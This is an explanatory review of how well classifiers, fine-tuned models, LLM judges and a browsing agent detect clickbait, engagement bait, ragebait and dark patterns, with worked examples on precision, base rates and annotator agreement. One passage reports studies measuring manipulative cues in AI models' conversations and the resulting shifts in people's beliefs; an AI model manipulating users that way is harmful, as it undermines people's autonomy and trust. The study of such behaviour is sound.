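# Can classifiers reliably detect manipulative design intent in online content?

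## Manipulative content and how classifiers are judged

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an item, such as "manipulative" or "not manipulative" to a headline, a post or a web page. Researchers, platforms and regulators use classifiers (also called detectors) to look for clickbait, engagement bait, deceptive interface designs and emotionally manipulative language in more content than people could read. The word "manipulation" usually implies that someone meant to steer someone else, but the program receives only text, an image or a page layout. Whether it can infer the intent behind the content depends on what it has learned to recognise, and an accuracy figure does not show whether it can.

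### Form, effect and intent

The mattress firm Emma Sleep advertised a limited-time discount on its British website every day from 13 January to 31 October 2022 and from 1 December 2022 to 2 March 2024, typically with a countdown timer. When one offer ran out, the same or a very similar one replaced it at once or soon after. The company accepted these facts in the High Court's *Consent Order* (2026), in a case brought by Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA (2026) announced that Emma Sleep had admitted breaking consumer law with misleading timers.

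Form, effect and intent are separate facts about such a timer. Its *form* is what anyone can observe in the content itself, such as the digits, the words "limited time" and its place in the steps to checkout. Its *effect* is how it changes what people believe, feel or do, for instance whether they buy sooner. The *intent* behind it is what its maker, or whoever set the maker's goal, was trying to bring about.

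Form is the easiest of these to record, but one look at a page may not be enough to tell a true timer from a false one. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) found 393 countdown timers on shopping websites. A program revisited the sites every four hours for five days, and the researchers watched the screenshots as a video. In 157 cases the timer started again with the same offer, or ran out while the offer stayed valid. Emma Sleep has now promised the court that its timers will end when the promotion ends, and that no substantially similar promotion will follow within 28 days (21 after a Black Friday sale). On the day a buyer sees it, a timer that meets these terms can look identical to one that doesn't. Five days of watching would not always reveal the difference either, since a sale might return after two weeks.

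The effect of countdown timers on buyers is less certain than their popularity suggests. In *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail*, Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith (2023) combined a meta-analysis with new experiments and concluded that the boost time-limited offers give in physical shops may not appear online. Lamberton said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals* that the team varied the discount size and product type, but a countdown clock never made people pay more or buy more readily. *The Time is Ticking* (2023), an exploratory study of 245 people in a simulated shop, compared no offer, a plain discount, and a discount with a fake timer. Both discounts made people favour the discounted product, so the discount itself explains at least part of the effect seen with the timer. Participants also called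 the timers manipulative and unethical. A timer can therefore be false and have the form of a pressure tactic without increasing sales.

A shop that runs a false timer often intends to hurry its buyers, but a marketing team that keeps renewing a successful sale, or a shopkeeper who installs a timer plug-in and never changes the settings, could produce the same screen. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that supply such designs, two of which openly advertised features for deceptive messages. Of 17 sites that displayed invented stock levels, eight used third-party code to generate the numbers. The shopkeeper and the programmer who wrote the code may have had different intentions, so it is unclear whose intent a detector would be reporting.

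In conversations with AI models, manipulative language also does not reliably predict the effect on people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants and counted manipulative cues in a model's messages separately from changes in what people believed and did. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the changes. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, took prompts for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion from four earlier projects and compared the resulting ratings with the belief shift of 1,035 people, measured as the change in each person's rating of a statement from before to after the conversation. The prompts' ratings did not correlate with the size of the shift.

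### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately steers another person's decision by exploiting a weak point in how that person decides, in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily discover. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open. Persuasion offers reasons that the other person can weigh, while coercion narrows the options until only one sensible choice remains.

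On this view, deception is one kind of manipulation. Someone who wants their partner to clean the house might lie that the partner's mother is coming to visit, and the partner then acts rationally on a false belief. Manipulators can also exploit desires, emotions or biases, such as the tendency to value what others seem to value, without saying anything false. Nudges are deliberate changes to the setting in which people choose, and some are manipulative while others are not. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, but they think it plausible that placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is, even if the benefit justifies it.

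The hiddenness requirement is open to dispute. The philosopher Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) discusses nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative even though the targets usually know what is going on. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly attempts at covert influence that failed to stay covert, but this seems a strained description of, for example, a teenager nagging for a phone. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery that leaves a person with a faulty belief, emotion or reason, or as pressure that stops short of coercion.

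Most of these cases fit a broad definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, rather than giving reasons. Whether manipulation must also be intentional is disputed. The definition may be too broad, since graphic smoking warnings and a good suit at a job interview can both sway people without telling them anything new, yet neither is obviously manipulative. Shlomo Cohen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses at length, holds that there is no clear boundary, only greater or lesser resemblance to the standard cases.

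Most detectors are built to find something narrower. *Engagement bait* is a post that solicits likes, shares, comments or anger to gain reach, such as "Share if you love your mum. Most people will just scroll past." *Clickbait* is engagement bait designed to get clicks by withholding or exaggerating information in a headline or post, such as "He opened his grandfather's toolbox and could not believe what was inside." A *dark pattern*, or deceptive pattern, is an interface design that steers users into choices against their interests. One example is confirmshaming, which words the option to decline in a way that shames the user. Mathur and colleagues found 169 instances, with buttons such as "No thanks, I like paying full price".

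Whether even that button counts as manipulative depends on the definition. The researchers classed confirmshaming as not covert, because users can see that the design is meant to influence them. An annotator who defines manipulation as hidden influence could reasonably leave it out, while one who defines it as pressure would include it.

### How a classifier is made

Building a classifier usually starts with examples that people have labelled by hand. Mathur and colleagues made a small one whose only job was to tell product pages from other pages, so that their crawler knew where to go, and it shows most of the steps. They labelled 714 web addresses, divided evenly between the two kinds. They then turned each address into *features*, numbers that describe it: its length, how many slashes and hyphens it had, whether the word "product" appeared in it. Finally they fitted a logistic regression,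 a formula that gives each feature x a weight w, adds everything up, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until the positive examples tend to get high scores and the negative ones low scores. The crawler ranked links by score and tried the most likely one first. A detector that has to answer yes or no also needs a *threshold*, say 0.5, above which an item counts as positive. The researchers tested the program with cross-validation. They divided the examples into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing once. On average, the program labelled 83% of the addresses correctly.

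The procedure would be the same if the labels were "clickbait" and "not clickbait". The program learns whatever patterns in the features tend to accompany the label, whether or not they are relevant to what the label means.

Hand-picked features are no longer necessary. Builders make a *fine-tuned detector* by taking a pretrained language model, which has already learned a great deal about wording from large amounts of text, and training it further on labelled examples of the task. It can do worse on material that differs from those examples, a problem known as distribution shift. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that receives the item in a prompt, often with a definition of what to look for, and replies with a label or a rating. It usually isn't trained on the task, so the builder doesn't need a training set, but somebody still has to label test items to find out how often the judge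 is right.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Accuracy, the share of items that get the right label, is a poor guide when one label is rare. Mathur and colleagues needed a list of shopping sites, so they tested a commercial service from the web-traffic company Alexa on 500 sites they had labelled themselves, of which 57 were shops. The service was 89% accurate but missed 93% of the shops. Labelling every site "not a shop" would have been 88.6% accurate. A competing service, Webshrinker, was only five percentage points more accurate but missed 18% of the shops.

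Two other measures reveal this kind of failure. *Recall* is the share of positive items that the detector flags, which was 7% for the Alexa service. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are actually positive. It depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are positive.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 posts are manipulative, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning it wrongly flags one in twenty harmless posts.

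| | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. More than five in six of the flagged posts are harmless, although the detector catches nearly everything it should and makes few mistakes on any single harmless post. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate p:

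precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The same detector would have a precision of 95% on a balanced test set, where half the posts are manipulative. Mathur and colleagues found at least one dark pattern on about 11.1% of the shopping sites they crawled, and at that rate the detector's precision would be 69%. At a base rate of 1%, its builders would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%, without losing any recall, for even half of its flags to be correct. So a precision figure means little unless readers know how common positives were in the test data and how common they are where the detector will run.

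Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more manipulative ones. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative. Random guessing gives 50%. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't reflect the base rate, because it always compares one positive with one negative, however rare positives are in practice. A detector like the one in the table would typically have an AUROC well above 90%.

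### When annotators disagree

All these scores compare the program with human labels, and people who label manipulation do not always agree. The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would give:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The value is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

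Suppose two annotators each mark 100 of 1,000 posts as manipulative, with 50 posts in common. They agree on 900 posts, or 90%, made up of the 50 that both marked and the 850 that neither did. But two people who each marked a tenth of the posts at random would agree on 82% of them, so kappa is only 0.44. If the first annotator's labels are used as the answer key, the second annotator's precision and recall are both 50%. A program that reached 90% on both against the same key might be better than the second annotator at spotting manipulation, or it might equally have learned the first annotator's habits.

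Test-makers try to get around disagreements between labelers by taking a majority vote or discussing them. In the dark-patterns study, two researchers examined 200 of 1,768 groups of similar page text and reached a kappa of 0.74. The team discussed and resolved the disagreements, then one researcher examined the remaining groups alone. The researchers also visited the websites for context, and their work was careful by the standards of the field. But most of the labels still depend on one person's interpretation of what the team had agreed, and when a concept has no clear boundary, the final label can hide a real difference of opinion.

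High agreement does not show what the annotators agreed about. Two people who look at the same screenshot of a timer will readily agree that it is a timer, and perhaps that it looks pushy, but neither has gone back to the site the next day, asked a buyer, or read the marketing team's emails. If their instructions ask for intent, they have to guess it from the design's appearance, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn which designs prompt that guess.

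## Detecting clickbait and engagement bait

In theory, clickbait works by opening a *curiosity gap*. The headline makes readers notice that they lack some information and implies that a click will supply it. *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea from Loewenstein's research, which suggests that people are more curious when they already know something about the subject and expect the answer to settle the matter at once. Such headlines are hard to write because people skip those that tell them the whole story or too little to make them care.

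### Cues in the wording

A program can't observe curiosity, so builders look for wording that tends to go with it. The most direct cue is a missing noun. Potthast and Hagen (2018), in *The Clickbait Challenge 2017*, give "This actor fell ..." as a typical opening, which omits the name that would have answered the reader's question. Another word has to replace the name, which changes the headline's grammar. Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes You CLIC*, found that determiners (words like "this") were 2.3 times as frequent in Croatian clickbait as in other headlines, and pronouns 1.9 times. Proper nouns and numbers were more common in the other headlines.

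Molina and colleagues list seven clickbait cues that recur in research and industry advice: questions, numbered lists, question words such as "why", demonstratives such as "this", positive superlatives, negative superlatives, and modal verbs such as "should". Some classifiers count exclamation marks, capital letters, slang, or how often the headline addresses the reader as "you".

A mismatch between headline and article is harder to use, because the program needs both texts. Only two of the earlier detectors that Potthast and Hagen reviewed used the linked article, for example by measuring how close its meaning was to the headline's. But exaggeration is hard to judge without the article. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", an example from Facebook, misleads only because the article is about people who eat too many apples.

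The early detectors turned such cues into numbers and fitted a formula or a set of decision trees to them. Their builders reported F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and are high only when both are high. The scores ranged from about 0.75 to 0.95, but each team used its own data, and Potthast and Hagen considered some of the data sets deficient.

### The Clickbait Challenge 2017

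Potthast, Hagen and their colleagues organised a public competition to get comparable results. They sampled 38,517 tweets linking to articles, which 27 large news publishers had posted between December 2016 and April 2017. Five crowdworkers rated each tweet as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting. The organisers chose a graded scale because every tweet with a link is meant to attract clicks to some extent, and readers differ about how much is too much.

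The raters still disagreed a good deal. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.21, and it rose only to 0.36 when the organisers merged the four grades into two. Lack of training does not seem to explain the disagreement, since trained experts had reached just 0.35 on an earlier, smaller collection.

The competitors received 19,538 of the tweets, with the articles, and wrote programs that gave each tweet a score between 0 and 1. The organisers ran the programs on the remaining 18,979, which the teams had never seen. They ranked the entries by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between a program's score and the raters' mean. A hundred teams registered and 13 finished. The winner's error was 0.033, compared with 0.0735 for a program that gave every tweet the same average score. The square roots of these figures, about 0.18 and 0.27, give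 the typical error on the 0-to-1 scale.

As a yes-or-no detector, the winning entry had a precision of 72%, a recall of 65% and an F1 of 0.683. Its accuracy was 86%, but another entry that found barely 1% of the clickbait still had an accuracy of 76%.

### Fine-tuned language models

Between 2019 and 2022, developers increasingly fine-tuned pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa to detect clickbait, according to the review of earlier work in *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025). *ClickGuard* (Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) presents a current detector that combines this approach with the older one of counting hand-picked features. One part of the detector processes the headline with BERT. The other starts with 18 features, including length and the number of pronouns, adverbs, slang words and question marks, and keeps the ten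 most useful. A further layer sets how much weight each part gets for a given headline.

Chawla and colleagues tested it on three data sets:

| Data, as Chawla and colleagues describe them | Items | Share clickbait | Accuracy of always giving the commoner label | ClickGuard's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from news and viral sites | 32,000 | 50% | 50% | 96.9% |
| Webis Clickbait Corpus 2017 | 22,033 | 71% | 71% | 94.4% |
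| Clickbait Challenge 2017 | 2,388 | 34% | 66% | 92.1% |

The 94% is not directly comparable with the 2017 winner's 86%. The Challenge also used the Webis corpus, but the data do not match. *Fishing for Clickbaits in Social Images and Texts* (2017), a paper from the competition, reports about one clickbait post for every three others in the main training set, while ClickGuard's version has roughly the reverse ratio. Chawla and colleagues also list National Geographic and The Hindu as sources, and neither was among the Challenge's 27 publishers. Their third data set is far too small to be the Challenge's, though it has exactly as many headlines as one that Agrawal published in 2016. The ClickGuard paper also describes using a single 20% share of the data for both validation and testing. If the team chose its settings on the same headlines it used for testing, the reported accuracies are somewhat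 inflated.

The program reached 88% accuracy on the first data set using only the hand-picked counts, with no representation of what the headlines meant. Those headlines come from outlets as different as BuzzFeed and Wikinews, so a program could classify many of them correctly just by recognizing the outlets' house styles.

Chawla and colleagues also randomly altered test headlines by adding typos, swapping in synonyms, removing common words, deleting words or shuffling the order. ClickGuard's score changed by less than 0.08 on average for each kind of alteration, while the scores of versions that used only the counts changed by 0.42 to 0.48. The team presents this as robustness, which is right for typos. The shuffling result is more ambiguous, because a headline with its words in random order may no longer promise or withhold anything, yet its score hardly changes. Random alterations are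 also an easier test than deliberate rewording to escape detection.

### LLM judges

Prompted large language models, which might be better at noticing what a headline leaves out, did worse than a small fine-tuned model in a test by Anđelić and colleagues. The test used 2,907 headlines from 30 Croatian news sites. Five volunteers had labelled each headline without seeing the article, with a kappa of 0.53. BERTić, a fairly small model pretrained on South Slavic languages, reached an F1 of 0.78 after fine-tuning. The best prompted model, the small open model Mistral 7B, reached 0.73. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached at most 0.68, about the same as a logistic regression on word frequencies. These scores may overstate how well the models detect clickbait, because just over half of the headlines were clickbait. If F1 refers to the clickbait label, as it usually does, a program that flagged every headline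 would score about 0.7.

Adding labelled examples to English prompts raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.60 to 0.68, but adding a written definition of clickbait lowered it to 0.43, possibly because the volunteers were using a looser idea of clickbait than the definition. OpenAI has released several newer models since, so the gap may have narrowed.

Anđelić and colleagues found that the prompted models generally missed headlines that withheld the key fact in a calm, serious tone instead of the usual clickbait style. One headline they missed translates as "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing", and never reveals who "he" is. The models also wrongly flagged "Sensation: Niko Kovač new Bayern coach", which gives the news in full, and a report that five American soldiers had died in Iraq within 24 hours.

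Ragebait, meaning posts written to provoke anger, is a harder case because it is usually defined by intent. In *From Detection to Characterization*, Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) define it as content "deliberately designed to provoke anger or outrage" for attention. They asked GPT-5.4 mini whether Japanese posts on X seemed intended to anger readers and were likely to do so. It labelled 822 of 20,000 randomly chosen posts as ragebait, about 4%. The team trained a first detector on these labels, used it to find 30,000 more candidates for GPT to label, and then fine-tuned several Japanese language models on a balanced selection of 18,558 posts. A majority vote of the best three models was 84% accurate.

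That figure measures how well the small models reproduced GPT's labels. On a sample of 200 posts, GPT's labels matched those of each of two crowdworkers about 75% of the time (kappa 0.50), nearly as often as the crowdworkers agreed with each other (78.5%, kappa 0.57). That is a respectable result for such a vague concept. But half of the test posts were ragebait, so the detector's precision on ordinary posts is unknown.

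Qi and colleagues also found that flagged posts spread faster and drew angrier replies, but this is weak evidence for their claim that the detector finds intentional provocation. The flagged posts were more often about politics, discrimination and vaccines, subjects on which sincere posts also make people angry, and GPT's labels for the training data were based partly on how angry readers were likely to be. For example, GPT and both crowdworkers labelled as ragebait a post claiming that people who call themselves neither left-wing nor right-wing are almost always right-wing. Its author may have wanted to start an argument or may simply have believed the claim.

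### Whether detectors share a target

Clickbait detectors can score well on their own test data and still have learned different things. Molina and colleagues ran four detectors, with reported accuracies of 90% to 96%, on the same 371 headlines. All four gave the same label to only 47% of the headlines.

Molina and colleagues' pairwise results imply that the detectors each labelled between 60% and 74% of the headlines as clickbait. Four unrelated detectors with those rates would all agree by chance about 20% of the time. The actual detectors agree more than chance would predict, but only modestly, with kappa for the six pairs ranging from about 0.2 to 0.5.

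The training labels explain part of this. Two detectors were trained on headlines that people had labelled individually. The other two were trained on headlines labelled by source, with everything from an outlet such as BuzzFeed counted as clickbait and everything from one like the Wall Street Journal counted as not. The pair with human labels agreed most often, on 78% of headlines, with a kappa of about 0.5, similar to the agreement among the Croatian volunteers. The pair with source-based labels agreed on 64%, with a kappa of about 0.2, so even the same labelling shortcut led to different concepts of clickbait.

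The flagged headlines did not reliably win more clicks. In a first experiment, 149 people each saw eight headlines, one for each of seven clickbait cues and one with no cues, and could press "read more". Three detectors had flagged the headlines with cues. The plain headlines got 84 clicks, while each of the other kinds got 55 to 77, and people rated the plain ones as more intriguing. But the headlines were about different subjects, and one of the plain ones announced a secret deal that let Iran expand its nuclear programme, which was likely to interest people however it was phrased.

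The team therefore wrote eight headlines for that one story and showed each of 249 people a single version. Clicks did not differ significantly, but with about 31 people per headline, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. On social media, however, headlines with lists, demonstratives or question words received more shares, comments and reactions than non-clickbait in the analyses for three of the four detectors, possibly because of the stories' topics. A flag from one of these detectors is poor evidence that a headline will attract readers.

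### How platforms use detectors

Facebook first tried to detect clickbait from how readers behaved. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) described two signals: whether people who clicked on a link came straight back, and whether many people clicked but few liked or discussed the story. Pages were still relying on clickbait two years later, so Facebook added a filter for wording, described in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016). Staff categorised tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information needed to understand the article or exaggerated its content. A program then looked for phrases that were common in clickbait headlines but absent from others, much as an email spam filter does.

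In December 2017 the company extended this approach to engagement bait. Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, gave the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" and said that such posts exploit the ranking algorithm, which gives more reach to posts that get more reactions. Facebook named five kinds, which Search Engine Journal described at the time:

- vote baiting, which turns likes, comments or shares into votes
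- react baiting, which asks people to show how they feel with a reaction
- share baiting, for example telling people to share a post with ten friends for a chance to win a car
- tag baiting, which asks people to tag their friends
- comment baiting, which solicits comments

Teams at Facebook reviewed and categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to train a machine-learning model. The platform then showed flagged posts to fewer people and imposed stricter penalties on Pages that used the tactic repeatedly. Posts asking for help, advice or recommendations, such as missing-child reports, fundraisers or requests for travel tips, were exempt. By early 2019 Facebook had extended the system to more than 20 languages, to comments and to the audio in videos. Silverman and Huang gave no figures for its errors.

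The exemptions are sensible, but they depend on what a post asks for rather than the poster's intent. A Page that shares missing-child notices mainly to gain followers would be exempt, while someone who sincerely wants to know how many of their friends are Aries might not be.

Meta, which owns Facebook, still has rules against both clickbait and engagement bait. Its *Engagement Bait* guideline covers posts that explicitly ask for engagement, unless they include a specific call to action, such as finding a missing person or signing a petition. Its *Clickbait Links* guideline lists withheld information, phrases like "You won't believe...", capital letters and excessive exclamation marks. Meta kept both guidelines when it dropped fourteen others in July 2025, including one on sensationalist health content, according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. How far a post falls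 in the feed depends partly on the system's confidence and the poster's record, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*.

YouTube puts more emphasis on whether videos deliver what their titles and thumbnails promise. YouTube (2024) announced stronger enforcement against those that do not, starting in India. YouTube's *Spam Policy* now bans "malicious clickbait", such as a title that offers a full sports match when the video contains only a clip. Creators may ask viewers to like or subscribe but may not post a stream of repetitive polls such as "Click the heart if you like food". Google (2026) announced an update in February to reduce clickbait and sensational content in Discover, its feed of recommended articles, but did not say how the system recognises either. Its accompanying advice to publishers, quoted in Momentic's *Google updates its Get on Discover recommendations*, is to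 avoid exaggerating details and withholding information, the same two criteria that Facebook's reviewers used in 2016.

### From definition to label

Several of these definitions mention purpose, but the labels mostly don't record it. Peysakhovich and Hendrix described clickbait headlines as ones that "intentionally leave out crucial information", yet Facebook's reviewers only had to decide whether information was missing or exaggerated. Potthast and Hagen wrote of messages "foremost designed" to entice readers, but had crowdworkers rate how heavily each tweet used clickbait techniques. The crowdworkers in the ragebait study considered intention, but they judged it from the post alone. None of these projects asked the writers what they intended.

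It is hard to think of a reason to post "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" other than to gain reach. The intent behind the headline about the man who needed no editor is less clear. Its writer may have hidden the name to win clicks, or may have thought the photograph beside it made the name unnecessary. The Croatian volunteers labeled it clickbait without knowing which was true, and a detector learns only from their label.

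## Detecting dark patterns in interfaces

A dark pattern may depend on wording, layout or the order of events. A pushy message about low stock depends on its wording, while a pale "decline" button depends on colour and size. A subscription that is hard to cancel may seem normal until someone tries to cancel it. Researchers have built detectors that analyse page text, screenshots or a record of a whole visit, and the type of input limits which patterns a detector can find.

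### Page text

Much of the data in this field comes from the 2019 crawl by Mathur and colleagues. Their program found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites, then imitated a shopper by trying to choose a size or colour, add the product to the cart and go to the checkout. In a check of 100 pages, it reached the checkout on 66.

The program cut each page into small blocks of text, such as a button or a line under the price, and saved about 13 million of them. Replacing all numbers with a placeholder and removing repeats left about 1.3 million. The team then used clustering, which groups similar items without labels, to sort these blocks by their words into 10,277 groups. The clustering only put similar messages together, without identifying dark patterns, so that one researcher could scan the groups and discard most of them, leaving 1,768 for the team to examine closely.

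The team found 1,818 dark patterns of 15 types on 1,254 sites. Nearly three-quarters were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393) or activity messages such as "9 people are viewing this" (313). The team found only five cases of hidden costs and seven of sites adding products to the cart without being asked. These may be rare, but the method was also better suited to finding pushy wording than a late charge with an ordinary name like "Care & Handling". The researchers call their total a lower bound because they analyzed only the text of product, cart and checkout pages.

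They also found 234 deceptive instances on 183 sites, mostly the false timers but also invented stock levels.

In *Dark patterns in e-commerce*, Yada, Feng and colleagues (2022) used the crawl to train a fully automatic classifier. After removing blank and duplicate entries, they had 1,178 dark-pattern texts. They collected 14,208 other texts from the same sites and randomly chose 1,178 as negative examples. The best model, a large version of RoBERTa, labelled 97.5% of the texts correctly in cross-validation.

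That score is less impressive than it looks, because the two kinds of text were easy to tell apart. Positive examples included "In Stock only 3 left" and "No thanks. I don't like free things", while the negatives included "International Shipping Policy" and "Clothes, Shoes & Accessories". Even simple models that only counted words were 95% to 96% accurate. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024), which tests similar models on the same data, says the negatives came from sites without dark patterns. If so, the models could also have benefited from differences between the sites.

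The base rate is a bigger problem, because half of the test texts were dark patterns but very few texts on live sites are. With a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 96.7%, the best model must have wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the harmless test texts. If it were run on the 1.3 million distinct texts from the original crawl, and 1,818 of those were dark patterns, it would find about 1,760 of them and wrongly flag about 20,000 other texts. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

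Even a correct flag does not show whether the message is true. The crawl's dataset records whether the researchers found each instance deceptive, but Yada and colleagues used all the instances as positive examples. A shop that really has three items left therefore gets the same label as one that invented the number.

### Screenshots

In *AidUI*, Mansur, Salma and colleagues (2023) built a detector that needs only a screenshot. They listed 27 classes of dark pattern and chose ten that people can recognise from a single screen. This excluded patterns that usually take several screens to show up, such as products sneaked into the cart.

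AidUI looks for several kinds of clue:

- A neural network finds icons such as star ratings, advertising symbols and switches that are already on. The team trained it on 16,320 artificial images, made by pasting icons onto screens from Android apps.
- Text-recognition software extracts the words, and hand-written rules look for phrases such as "only [number] in stock".
- For each block of text that matches a rule, the program measures how bright it is and how large it is compared with its neighbours. On one airline's page, for example, "Continue" was much larger than the option to skip paying for a seat.

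The clues count as votes for particular dark patterns, and each screen can receive up to two labels.

Mansur and colleagues tested AidUI on 501 screenshots, 258 of which contained a total of 301 dark patterns. It averaged 66% precision and 67% recall. It did better on five patterns that rely on stock phrases, such as low-stock and activity messages, with about 87% precision and 80% recall, but the test set had only 88 examples of these five. The team writes that AidUI produces few false positives, although it flagged a dark pattern on about 14% of the screens that had none.

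UIGuard, also from 2023, combines image recognition and text rules in a similar way for mobile apps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, give its precision as 0.82 and its recall as 0.77, though a table in the same paper lists 0.83 and 0.82. Both pairs are well above AidUI's, but the two programs were tested on different screens and partly different patterns. For close buttons that are tiny or move around, UIGuard had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.94.

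Both programs did worst on disguised advertisements, where AidUI's precision was 32% and UIGuard's was 24%. This is not surprising, since a well-disguised advertisement looks like ordinary content. The problem may still be solvable, because Li and colleagues report 86% precision and 86% recall for a tool built specifically to detect disguised advertisements on web pages.

A screenshot is weak evidence of intent. Mansur and colleagues note that designers may introduce dark patterns unintentionally, and they see AidUI partly as a way to help developers notice their own mistakes. A pale "decline" button could also come from an AI tool that generates interfaces.

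### Language models

Hand-written rules fail when a message is worded unexpectedly. Large language models should cope better with such variation, and several teams have tried prompting them instead. Li and colleagues report results for one such detector, by Sazid and colleagues, which works on text. On low-stock messages, it had a precision of 99% and a recall of 94%. On forced registration, where a site makes people create an account to complete a task, it found every case but had a precision of only 4%. The precision was probably this low because forced registration was rare, with just six cases in the 2019 crawl.

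DeceptiLens, which Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) report that DeceptiLens analyses static material such as screenshots and gives a structured explanation with each label. An explanation is more useful than a score alone because a reviewer can look up the button or sentence it mentions and disagree with it. But a model can also explain a wrong label convincingly.

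DeceptiLens also shares AidUI's main limitation. Sun and colleagues, citing the DeceptiLens paper, note that a screenshot is not enough to reliably judge some deceptive patterns, because they emerge only as a user clicks from one page to the next. For example, a link labelled "Your privacy rights" can look helpful but lead to a form for something else.

### Agents that go through the whole process

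Sun and colleagues therefore tested an agent, a language model that operates a web browser by itself, on the websites of 456 data brokers from California's official register. Data brokers trade in personal information. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to find out what personal information a company holds about them, and brokers have to provide a way to ask, so an obstructive website can keep people from using that right. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, had to find the relevant privacy pages, explore the request form without submitting it and report any dark patterns with evidence.

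The researchers first labelled 100 randomly chosen brokers by hand. An annotator in California went through each request process with their own personal data, up to the point of submission, and recorded the screen. The annotators then judged whether the site violated a reasonable expectation of clarity and simplicity and, if so, how it hindered the user. Experiments have shown that dark patterns can influence people's decisions, but these labels record a judgment about the design, not whether anyone gave up on a request.

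Two annotators independently labelled 20 brokers, with a kappa of only 0.52. After discussing their disagreements, they labelled 20 more and reached 0.74. One of them then labelled the remaining 60 alone. The annotators found 14 kinds of dark pattern, and the team tested the agent on the eight that appeared at least 20 times.

The agent ran with four different prompts, each adding something to the one before:

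| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and definitions | 70.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Plus the role of an auditor for a regulator | 63.6% | 49.9% | 73.3% |
| Plus example scenarios | 83.5% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning in the examples | 86.7% | 88.0% | 74.4% |

Each combination of a broker and a pattern counts as one yes-or-no decision. The scores imply that the annotators answered "yes" for about 37% of the combinations, so a program that always answered "no" would have been about 63% accurate. Telling the agent that it was an auditor made it answer "yes" more often but no better at distinguishing good designs from bad ones. The examples helped most, and the further gain from adding step-by-step reasoning was small enough to be due to chance.

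When the agent correctly reported a pattern with the best prompt, its explanation cited the right evidence 98.5% of the time. However, its overall scores may overstate how well it would do on new websites, because Sun and colleagues based many of the example scenarios on the same 100 brokers they used for testing. They removed details that identified brokers, but the agent still received descriptions of the kinds of obstacles it was about to meet. They could not check its accuracy on the other 356 brokers because they had no human labels for them.

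The scores also leave out every visit that the agent failed to complete. The browser software reported that it had completed 95% of the visits to the labelled brokers. A stricter check put this at 87%, and at 79% for the other 356. So the researchers excluded 13 of the labelled brokers and about 75 of the others. They sorted the failures into six types:

- crashes, network problems and timeouts (26.7%)
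- CAPTCHAs and other barriers to automated visitors (25.8%)
- forms that the agent reached but did not fully explore (24.4%)
- request pages that it could not find (10.1%)
- instructions in a format that it could not use, such as some PDFs (7.8%)
- errors in its own planning or output (5.1%)

Excluding these visits makes sense for measuring how well the agent judges what it has seen, but not for estimating how many dark patterns it would find across a list of websites. If the 13 excluded brokers had as many dark patterns on average as the rest, and all of these counted as misses, recall would fall from 74% to about 65%. The excluded brokers may well have had more, because a request page that an agent cannot find could also be hard for people to find, which would itself be a dark pattern. The team conservatively counted such cases as failures.

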